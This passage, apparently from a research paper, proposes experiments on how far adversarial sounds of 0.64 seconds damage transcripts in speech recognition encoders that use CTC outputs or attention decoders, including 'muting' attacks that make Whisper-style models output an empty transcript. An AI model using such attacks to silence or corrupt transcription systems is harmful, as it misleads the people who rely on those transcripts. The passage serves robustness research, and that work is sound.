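To test this directly, researchers would train several copies of one encoder on the same data, one without chunks and the others with chunks of perhaps 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds. Restricting a finished model wouldn't be a fair substitute, since Whisper's transcript became empty at k = 10 without any attack. Each encoder would need both a CTC output and an attention decoder. The researchers would then train 0.64-second sounds against every version, from several random starts and at several positions, and count the wrong words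 at each distance from the sound.

If receptive fields matter as the image results suggest, the damage in the CTC models should spread further as the chunks get longer. In the models with a decoder, muting should remain possible even with short chunks, because it needs only one decision, to end the transcript. Testing whether an attack can change a particular distant word without ending the transcript early would show how much of the damage comes from the encoder.

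Borgholt and colleagues trained three models that could be used for a smaller version of the same test: a CTC model, a CTC model with an added attention layer, and a model with an attention decoder. If the added layer makes the CTC model easier to attack from a distance, the likely cause is greater sensitivity to distant sound, since the form of the output hasn't changed. If only the model with a decoder is easy to silence, the cause is more likely to be the way it produces text.
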